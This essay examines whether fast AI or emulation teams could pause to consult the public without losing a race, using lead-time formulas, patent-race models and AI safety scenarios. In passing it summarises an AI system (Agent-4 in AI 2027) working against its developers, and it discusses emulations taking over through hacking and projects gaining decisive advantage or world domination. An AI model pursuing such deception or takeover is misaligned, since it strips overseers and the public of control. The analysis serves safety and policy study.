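# When Accelerated Teams Would Face No Competitors Able to Outrun Them

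## Fast teams, slower publics and the argument that speed wins

An accelerated team is a group of minds that does much more thinking per calendar month than biological humans can. Its members might be computer emulations of particular people or AI systems built from scratch. The team could do years of research and argument in a few weeks, and it could settle questions that affect everyone before most people had heard of them.

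A fast team could also stop and consult slower people. The usual reason to doubt that it would is the race argument, which says that if waiting means losing to a team that doesn't wait, the teams that end up making the decisions will be the ones that never consulted anyone. This argument rests on several separate claims, and it can fail if any one of them is false.

### Emulated researchers

Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* explained why anyone might want such a team. It presented joint work with Carl Shulman on whether emulated researchers could help build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can). Whole brain emulation means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The model is called an emulation, or sometimes an "upload".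 Salamon had in mind a copy so exact that it would have your behaviors, goals and voice.

The case for emulation starts with how dangerous the alternative looks. A very capable AI would rearrange the world to suit its goals, most changes on that scale would kill everyone, and Salamon thought it quite difficult to design an AI that would leave human arrangements in place. An emulation would at least start with a human's values, and people already know a fair amount about humans. Salamon's conference abstract on the same idea, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, proposed using that knowledge in advance to choose whose brains to copy and to design institutions that would give the copies good reason to behave. Many copies of fast emulations could also monitor later, less humanlike AI systems more closely. They would also have a lot of thinking time per unit of computing power,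 which favors working out the theory of a design over brute force.

Speed matters most in arms races, where developers have a reason to drop safety work. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, with the United States four years ahead of the runner-up. If the leader in a similar race reached emulation first and had enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, its four-year lead would give it 4,000 years of thinking time, which it could use to develop more careful safety measures.

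Salamon did not think emulation would be a stable stopping point. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Copies of a single person might take over through economic means or hacking, and long competition could erode the human values that made emulations attractive. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population.

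### What speed-up does to a month

A team's speed-up is the number of months of thinking it does in one calendar month. At a speed-up of 1,000, a one-month public consultation lasts 1,000 months for the team, or about 83 years, while the public has only a month to consider the question.

The team wouldn't have to experience the wait. Emulations are software, and Salamon noted that one could save a copy and restart it later, so presumably a whole team could switch itself off until the answer came. But the team couldn't switch off a rival, and the 83 years of thinking it gave up would matter to the race only if a rival kept working during that month.

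A thousandfold speed-up may be far out of reach for emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a blog post by djbinder, estimates that they would run at up to about five times real time and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour each. The simulation has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and thousands of chips must exchange results before each new step, which leaves little room to go faster. The same post puts human emulation decades away if AGI doesn't come first, and probably several years after AGI if it does. If that's about right, the first accelerated teams will consist of AI systems.

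### AI research teams

AI teams raise the same question, as the fictional scenario *AI 2027* illustrates. Published in April 2025, it follows an American company called OpenBrain month by month. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and among the copies "a year passes every week." A one-month consultation would feel to them like a little over four years. The company's human staff can barely follow along, and the public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

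The scenario also distinguishes thinking speed from the rate of progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times faster because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but its labor speeds up progress only about 50-fold because experiments need computing power that faster thinking doesn't supply. Rivals catch up by making progress, so no one can predict from thinking speed alone who will be ahead in a month.

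Real systems show the same split. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* described work from October 2026 in which researchers at OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used 1,946 AI agents to turn existing mouse-brain results into leads for laboratory tests. The agents took about half an hour, but the leads still have to be tested at laboratory speed. The work did not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

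Leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, but AI models were still weak at whole research projects that month. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a training technique that matched one human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

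### What counts as consultation

Consultation means putting a decision to ordinary people living at normal speed and waiting for an answer that can change it. A press release doesn't count, and neither does a poll that the team runs after it has acted. A panel of emulated citizens running at the team's own speed could answer within an hour, but it wouldn't count either, because nobody on it would be living at normal speed.

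Government oversight doesn't necessarily give the public a say either. After the leak in *AI 2027*, the White House and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee works at normal human speed and can change what the company does, but nobody asks the ordinary people who will have to live with the result.

### The race argument in five premises

Written out in full, the race argument looks like this:

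1. Consultation takes calendar time.
2. The team has rivals that do not consult.
3. Those rivals can catch up in the time that consultation takes.
4. A team loses its influence when a rival overtakes it.
5. The contest repeats until teams that do not consult dominate.

Premises 1 to 4 give the overtaking version, which concerns one contest: a rival passes the team while it waits.

*AI 2027* has a close parallel, with a pause for safety tests where a consultation would be. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and wants to stop using it until they know more. The leadership is interested. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent is two months behind. A pause would take time, DeepCent would not pause, two months might be all it needed, and the winner might get control over the future. Those are the four premises, and the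 characters need nothing more to talk themselves out of stopping. The CEO proposes extra safety training and monitoring, with the work going on at almost full speed. (The scenario has two endings, and in one of them OpenBrain does slow down.)

The selection version adds premise 5 and, unlike that story, depends on a long run of contests. No single delay has to be fatal, but over many rounds, teams that do not consult come to hold most of the resources, much as a slightly fitter variant spreads through a population.

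Bostrom (2004) gave the general form of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay Salamon also pointed to when warning that competition could destroy values. Bostrom described "eudaemonic" agents, which keep their consciousness and their interest in things like friendship, art and play. If keeping these traits reduced productivity, a country or other power could still protect them inside its own borders, but powers that cared only about their competitive position would outperform it. In the long run, that power would die out, dwindle to insignificance or give up the policy. Bostrom added that the long run could be short for uploads, whose population might double in days or less.

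Bostrom doesn't use consultation as an example, but it fits his pattern if it sets a team back more than it helps. He makes an exception for policies that happen to maximize total productivity. So if the public's answers improved the team's plans enough to make up for the delay, selection would not work against consultation. The race argument depends on the assumption that the answers would not improve the plans that much.

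Two details in the essay make the selection version of the argument harder to dismiss. First, agents can lose without going extinct. The eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. A team that consults could likewise carry on for centuries and matter less each year. Second, powers that expect to lose may drop a habit that puts them at a disadvantage before anyone has overtaken them, so a team could stop consulting because of competition it has only imagined.

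Bostrom's stated aim in the essay was to undermine confidence that evolution will keep going in good directions by default, and he did not predict any of this. He concluded that if competition does push the wrong way, only a singleton can stop it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines one as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world government could be a singleton, but so could a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. A singleton has no outside competitors, so no rival gains when it spends time on something unproductive.

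### Which premise each condition denies

There are three conditions under which the race argument might fail, and each one removes a different premise.

Premise 3 no longer holds when a team has a lead that no rival can close. Its rivals may be working as fast as they can and consulting nobody, but they can't catch up in the time that consultation takes. A lead is the calendar time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present position, so the leader can treat it as a time budget. In the extreme case, the leader prevents rivals from ever catching up. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to do this, and that a singleton would be a plausible result.

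Shared restraint among developers removes premise 2. The rivals still exist and may be close behind, but they are holding back too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario based on such restraint, offered as a recommendation and not a forecast. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Shared restraint can also lead to a singleton, since Bostrom counted a stable alliance of leading powers as one.

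Under the last condition, the transition is too short for selection to act, so premise 5 fails. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressure would favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But such pressure takes repeated rounds of competition to have an effect. If a settled order arrives after one or two rounds, and competition no longer decides who holds power, non-consulting teams cannot spread.

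The three replies are not equally strong. The selection version uses all five premises, so refuting premise 2 or premise 3 defeats both versions. A short transition defeats only the selection version. It leaves premises 1 to 4 intact, and a team could still lose the one contest that counted. That loss might even be worse in a short transition, because there would be no later round in which to recover.

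The discussion so far concerns only whether a team could consult, wait for the answer and still have the influence to act on it, which depends mostly on its rivals. Whether it would want to consult depends on its own values, or on those of whoever controls it. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Neither has a competitor to fear, but the republic would presumably be more likely to consult. Agent-4 is a worse case than the dictatorship, since in the story it cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats everything else as "an annoying constraint." Even a ten-year lead would not make it consult anyone. OpenBrain's safety team, by contrast, wants to stop, but DeepCent is two months behind.

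## How long a leader can wait before it is overtaken

A leading team can use part of its lead, measured in calendar time, to wait for answers. The formula below gives a rough idea of how long it can wait before it is overtaken. The formula is only an illustration and does not come from a published model.

Suppose the nearest rival is $L$ months behind. The team wants to keep a reserve of $m$ months, so it has $L - m$ to spend. Each consultation lasts $c$ months, and a share $f$ of the team's work has to stop until the answer arrives. One consultation then costs $f \times c$ months of progress, and the number the team can afford is

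$$N = \frac{L - m}{f \times c}$$

A team with a three-month lead that keeps one month in reserve can lose two months to consultations. If each consultation lasts half a month and holds up 40 percent of the team's work, it delays the team by a fifth of a month, so the team can hold ten. If each one holds up all of the work, the team can hold four. Five questions put to the public at once count as one consultation in the formula, because the team waits only once.

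Three months is toward the low end of the two to nine months that *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) assumes for a leading company using its own lead. For a lead secured by the US government, it assumes one to three years, which would allow 22 to 70 full waits with the same reserve and half-month consultations.

People who have considered spending a lead on safety differ widely on how much of it to keep in reserve. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could maybe spend six months of that on making its systems safe, which would leave three quarters of the lead. The blog post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. The company uses most of its lead in a pause and keeps some so that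 its AI systems can proceed safely once they take over running the project. If a team with a three-month lead kept Amodei's proportions, it could spend about three weeks waiting, which is enough for one full wait instead of the four that would fit in the whole lead.

### A lead in work and sole use of the speed-up

The formula is simplest when both sides think equally fast. If both run at 100 times human speed, a leader that waits half a month forgoes 50 months of human-speed thinking, but the rival needs half a month to do that much. The speed-up cancels out, and each month of full waiting shortens the lead by a month.

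A leader can wait longer when only it has the speed-up. In Salamon's comparison with the atomic bomb, the leader had four years before anyone else had emulations. A team running at a thousand times human speed could wait for three of those years and still do 1,000 years of thinking in the fourth.

In a smaller example, again with invented numbers, two teams start level and one begins working 100 times faster. After six months it has done 600 months of work, while its rival has done six. The rival will get the same speed-up in another 12 months. If the leader waits for 10 of those 12 months and works for the other two, its total rises to 800 months. The rival has done 18 by then, so the leader is still 782 months of work ahead, which the rival needs 7.8 months to do at its new speed.

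A leader that waits gives up progress, since it would be about 18 months ahead if it worked straight through. But the rival gains almost nothing from the wait, because the leader could do ten months of the rival's work in about three days. Once the rival has the speed-up too, each further month of waiting brings the rival a month closer to the leader.

In the formula, $L$ for this team is therefore nearly 18 months at the start of the wait, because the rival needs 12 months to get the speed-up and almost six more to redo the work. Counting only the time the team had been running would give six months.

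The example also assumes that thinking 100 times faster means progressing 100 times faster. If progress sped up only fourfold, as it does for OpenBrain with its fast coders in *AI 2027*, the same ten-month wait would leave the leader 3.5 months ahead, and waiting all 12 months would leave it 1.5 months ahead.

### Theft and imitation

Rivals can also copy a leader by stealing its models, using its algorithms, or training their own models on its models' outputs (distillation). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms, and the United States would produce nothing new to copy during a halt.

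Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out the mathematics. In Gan's model, the rival's own research moves it forward by $a$ each month, and copying closes a fraction $\delta$ of whatever gap is left. If the gap is $G_0$ when the leader halts, the rival catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. Take a rival that is six months behind, keeps pace with the leader, and gets about 80 percent of its progress from copying. When the leader stops, the rival's pace hardly changes at first. By the time it has closed half the gap, there is half as much left to copy, and its pace has dropped to about 60 percent of what it was. Near the end it has only its own research, which gives it 20 percent of its old pace. It takes 12 months to cover a gap that looked like six.

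Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project, though, and solved for the amount of copying that would produce it. The calculation explains how that estimate could be right, but it isn't independent evidence for it. If the lead were eight months, copying would have to supply 58 percent of the rival's progress, and if it were four months, 94 percent.

If it is right, a six-month lead allows 22 full waits instead of ten. In that case, a rival that depends on copying is weaker than its position suggests, and it would be weaker still with less to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the leader's longest possible pause from 12 months to 15.2. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals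 from copying its models. The roadmap post, by contrast, says that slowing down early is "basically free" if China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms.

A rival that stole the accelerated team's software and files, and had the chips to run them, would gain the speed-up and the 50 years of work at once, erasing the lead of nearly 18 months. AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against other governments, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China could obtain it right after they built it. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

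In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) was more hopeful about keeping secrets. Research may speed up enormously, but people would still be working in much the same companies and governments, so leaks and spying might become only a little more frequent. Kokotajlo wasn't particularly confident about this. The historical example was the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But a country with stolen bomb designs still has to make the plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model already works and the thief only needs chips to run it.

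### Progress that speeds itself up

When AI systems do the research, each advance can speed up the next one. In Gan's scenario, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. A rival six months behind on the same path would not yet be halfway when the leader finished.

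The leader's advantage has grown in capability but not in months, because the rival speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same point. If the leader stopped, the rival would still need six months to catch up.

A rival would need less time to catch up if computing power kept growing, as it does in Gan's model, where it doubles every six months whether or not the leader is working. A rival that had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing would retrace the leader's last six months in 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had the first time. If the leader kept one month of its lead in reserve and each consultation took half a month, it could wait for six full consultations instead of ten.

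The leader also accumulates chips while it waits. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the rival passes it after 12. The rival then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's could be at the same point. When the leader restarts, it has three years of extra chips and still reaches the top level first, in month 39.6.

A leader with far more computing power might recover after a rival overtakes it. This is a problem for premise 4 of the race argument, which says that an overtaken team loses its influence. But the leader would still spend more than two years in second place, and the rival might use that time to do something the leader couldn't undo.

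### Not knowing where the rival is

So far we have assumed that the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is. In practice, AI companies run new systems internally before anyone outside sees them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic model of competing AI firms, includes a lag before internal capabilities become visible. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. A leader that judges its rival by public models should subtract the lag from its apparent lead. If the team with a three-month lead is comparing itself with a rival's month-old systems, its real lead may be only two months, and it has time for two full waits instead of four.

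*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the frontrunner's chance of winning as a function of its lead divided by a measure of uncertainty about the technology itself. If both sides pause, a frontrunner whose lead is twice the uncertainty wins 88 percent of the time. If the uncertainty doubles and the lead stays the same, that falls to 73 percent.

Uncertainty also affects how much a frontrunner loses by pausing while the other side races. With a lead of 0.3 on the paper's scale, pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88 percent to 73 percent at the lower level of uncertainty, and from 73 percent to 62 percent at the higher one. More uncertainty makes the lead worth less, but pausing then reduces the chance of winning by slightly less, because more of the outcome depends on luck either way.

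The team with sole use of the speed-up is at greater risk if it misjudges how soon its rival will get it. Its plan to wait ten months depends on the rival needing twelve months to reach the same speed. If the rival needs only three and the team doesn't notice, the rival catches up after about nine months, while the team is still waiting.

A team that keeps watching doesn't have to commit itself to ten months. AI Futures Project makes this point about countries, saying that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. For a leader to restart while still ahead, Gan requires that the time to detect the rival's advance plus the time to restart be shorter than the rival's catch-up time. The leader therefore has to reserve enough of its lead to cover both delays. If the team with a three-month lead needs a month to notice and two weeks to restart, it should hold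 back a month and a half, which leaves enough for three full waits.

### Work that continues during a consultation

How much work a leader has to stop during a public consultation depends on what the public is asked. A consultation on whether to release a finished system might leave most research untouched, while one on whether to train a more capable system could stop nearly all of it. Halving the share of work that waits saves as much time as halving the length of the consultation.

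A leader needs only a little continued research to stay ahead of a rival that depends on copying. In Gan's model, it stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. In the main scenario, that takes about 0.86 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5 percent, the rival passes it after about 20 months. A leader just above the threshold keeps its lead but ends up with almost no time to react, because the catch-up time falls close to zero. If it puts 5 percent into research, the catch-up time never drops below 4.5 months. The budget formula describes a much stronger rival that copies nothing and does its own research as fast as the leader, so any slowdown reduces the lead.

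If the public says no, the team may also have to throw away some of the work it did during the consultation. Suppose 40 percent of the work waits and the team later discards a third of the rest. It has then lost 60 percent of the period's work, and it has time for six consultations instead of ten. The team could avoid the extra loss by keeping the work whatever the answer was, but then the answer couldn't change the decision, so the wait wouldn't count as consultation.

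## When a lead is too large for rivals to close

The waiting budget assumes that rivals keep working while the leader waits. Rivals that saw no hope of winning might give up instead. The race would then end early, and the leader could wait for as long as its rivals stayed out.

Economists studied this possibility in the 1980s with models of firms racing for a patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found in three small models that the outcome depends on whether the firm that is behind can "leapfrog" its rival and become the new favorite. If it cannot, it may do best to quit even if it has some chance of winning.

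### Why a follower gives up

In the simplest model, two firms look for the same discovery, and one starts slightly earlier. Each pays $c$ per month, and its monthly chance of success, $\mu$, rises with experience. If the prize is worth $V$, a firm expects to gain $\mu V - c$ a month, which is a loss early on and a profit later. A firm working alone would make money overall, but if both firms worked to the end, they would lose money.

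The firm that starts first always has more experience. If both firms keep going, it is the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. It won't quit after that, so the other firm, which still expects a loss, will have to quit. Both can work this out at the start, so the later firm drops out at once, however short the head start is.

This result holds only if the prize is too small for two firms to both profit from chasing it. A government that thought the prize was control over the future might spend almost anything for a small chance of winning, so the model gives little reason to think it would quit.

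Another of the models leaves out luck, and there the size of the prize matters less. A firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period it can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's moves one period late. When the finish is fairly close, the firms behave like this:

| Gap between the firms | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps or more | Takes one step | Quits |
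| One step | Sometimes one step, sometimes two | Sometimes quits, sometimes takes two steps |
| None | Takes two steps | Takes two steps |

A firm two steps behind can't catch up in one period unless the leader stands still. Otherwise, it can at best get within one step, where the cost of continuing the race offsets the expected gain from winning. The follower therefore quits, however large the prize, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace.

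A bigger prize does make the leader hurry when the gap is only one step. Suppose the prize is worth 10, two steps cost 2, and the leader needs one more step. If the leader goes slowly, the follower can take two steps and tie, and a tie is worth 5. The chase is therefore profitable for the follower only if the leader goes slowly more than 40 percent of the time. With a prize of 20, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

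The leader in this model slows down but never stops, because it gains nothing by stopping. A team that wanted to consult the public would benefit from stopping, and the same reasoning suggests how large a lead it would need. A follower can take two steps during a one-period stop. If the leader began three steps ahead, the follower would still be one step behind and would have used resources to reach a position worth nothing, so it would stay out of the race. A two-period stop would need a lead of five steps.

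Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If competition affects the winner, it does so only in the first stage. Who wins depends on the starting gap, but also on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, so a head start may not be enough against a more determined rival.

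### Luck and hidden progress

A lucky breakthrough can let a trailing firm take the lead in a race that looked settled. In the remaining model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the patent. The less experienced firm might make that invention first, and its advantage could then be large enough to drive out the former leader. So a firm that would quit if the research had only one stage may find it worth staying in for a while.

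The budget formula understates the risk of waiting because it has the rival advancing at a steady pace. Each month the leader waits also gives the rival another chance at a breakthrough, while the leader has stopped looking for one.

Secrecy has a similar effect. In the model with steps, a follower one step behind can catch up before the leader sees it move. If the delay in seeing a rival's work were half as long, the follower would compete only when it was within half a step. As the delay shrinks to zero, any lead is enough to make the follower quit. Better monitoring therefore discourages rivals from trying to catch up unseen, provided they know the leader is watching, and it also shows the leader when to restart.

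When progress is uncertain throughout a race, followers may ease off without quitting. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) also found that the leader works harder, and that both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

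A rival like that would use up the leader's budget slowly at first and then faster, as it came close enough to have a real chance. Gan's rival, which depends on copying, does the opposite. A leader that watched its rival for only the first month of a long wait could easily misjudge the rest.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which hurrying can cause a disaster, whereas hurrying in a patent race costs only money. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team's project then succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster.

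A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, $1 - e$ if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1 - e)$. The leader can therefore raise its safety until those two amounts are equal, which gives

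$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, the same lead supports a safety level of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. A leader can be completely safe once its lead is as large as the enmity.

If two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent at full enmity and 42 percent at half that. If neither team knows either team's capability, the risk at full enmity falls to 50 percent. Knowing the capabilities raises the risk on average because closely matched teams cut safety to beat each other. But a team that is far ahead chooses more safety when its rival knows about the lead. With a known lead of 0.8, it would choose a safety level of 0.8, compared with 0.5 if neither team knew the capabilities.

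Public consultation could replace safety in the model, since both slow a team down. A larger lead or a less hostile rival would then allow more consultation. But the leader in the model wants as much safety as the race allows, because a disaster leaves it with nothing. A team that ignored the public might lose nothing, so we can't conclude from its lead alone that it would consult them.

### People who are ahead in an experiment

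There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival technology companies. Each round, participants chose either Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner got a bonus of 100 units, worth £2, but could lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

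The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their choices in a gambling task didn't predict how they played.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analyses. In the most detailed one, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent ($p = 0.048$). But leaders who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, more likely to choose it again as their lead grew. In a simpler analysis, each step of lead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by an estimated 11 percent overall, but this was not significant at the 5 percent level. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moved them faster.

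So the experiment is weak evidence that leaders slow down, and it doesn't test an unbeatable lead. Nobody could be more than 2.5 steps ahead after five rounds. A follower could close that gap in another five if the leader played Safe, and the race had about a 33 percent chance of lasting long enough. Only winners could suffer a setback, which gave leaders in the experiment a reason to be cautious that real leaders might not have.

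The rival's last move was a much steadier predictor. In the detailed analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 83 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this association may not be causal.

### From a lead to control of the world

A discouraged rival can come back unless the leader is able to stop it from trying. Bostrom argued in the book *Superintelligence* that an AI project might become able to do this by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) summarized the argument for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7*.

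The leading project in a technology has often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A lead that size is rarely enough to dominate rivals, but Bostrom pointed out that AI progress might accelerate sharply as it approaches superintelligence. A project that began this acceleration slightly later could still be far weaker when the leader reached superintelligence, as in Gan's scenario. A leader six months ahead would then have six months to prevent its rival from reaching it too.

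Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a guest section of Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, and it normally sells or leases what it has, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. In wartime, the weaker parties form coalitions and share. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

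That multiple depends heavily on the budget. By the same calculation, a project that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase. One reader also objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or overpower a few armies. Christiano replied that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with taking other people's.

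Kokotajlo tried to show in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. He borrowed the rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Naval technology changed even faster, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. A country that got 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them.

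If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. Technology projects often have leads that long. The leader wouldn't need to out-research the rest of the world, since it could use everyone's public ideas while keeping its own ideas secret. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some project would get a decisive advantage this way.

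### The mistake in Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo later identified a serious mistake in the original argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If everyone's research sped up tenfold, the rival would find those ideas in about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

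The review compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If the leader makes only 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

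One reader wondered whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. But how long a team can consult depends on its lead in time. A team whose secrets used to keep it a year ahead would have a five-week lead, enough for two half-month consultations if it held none of that time back.

The correction matters much less if only the leader speeds up. If an accelerated team keeps its methods to itself, its lead in calendar time can grow, as in the earlier example of a team with sole use of the speed-up. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

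By the time of the review, the disagreement with Christiano had also narrowed. Christiano had agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo imagined a company using advanced technology for lobbying and activism to gain control of its government, rather than fighting it.

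A leader might also have such an advantage and not use it. In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it didn't try to dominate the world with them, and its monopoly didn't last. Readers of Grace's post argued about whether it could have succeeded by bombing Soviet cities during that monopoly. One thought it could, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany.

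A team that cares enough about other people to consult them might also be unwilling to conquer them. It would then have only as much time as its lead gave it, like any other team, unless there were a milder way to stop its rivals. Kokotajlo suggested one, in which the leading project helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

### Merging with the nearest rival

A team can also lengthen its lead by merging with its closest rival. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, because more teams usually meant more danger in their model and joint projects might also reduce enmity.

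How much a merger reduces the risk of disaster depends on which teams merge. With five teams of random capability between 0 and 1, full enmity and public information, the best team leads the second by one sixth on average, and the chance of disaster is 83 percent. If those two merge and are only as capable as the better one was, the average lead over the next team grows to one third, and the chance of disaster falls to 67 percent. If the two weakest teams merge instead and become no more capable, the chance of disaster stays the same, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team.

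The difficulty is that the runner-up may be in another country. A government can push its own companies to merge, but in *AI 2027* a merger of every American company would still leave DeepCent close behind. Pooling their chips might help the Americans pull away, but it might also look like preparation for conquest. If the merged project had a lead of 0.3 and the merger raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level it could maintain without being overtaken would drop from 0.6 to 0.3.

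A government might also miss some competitors within its own country. According to Grace's summary, very large projects might be easy to monitor, but a small project designed to be secret from the start could be hard to trace.

### Rivals that attack the leader

A firm that quits a patent race loses its chance at the prize and goes back to its other business. A country that expects a superintelligent rival to dominate it cannot drop out as safely, and it might do better to slow the leader down by force.

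*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the prospect of such a lead. It argues that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Since every state could expect sabotage, each would have a reason not to try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

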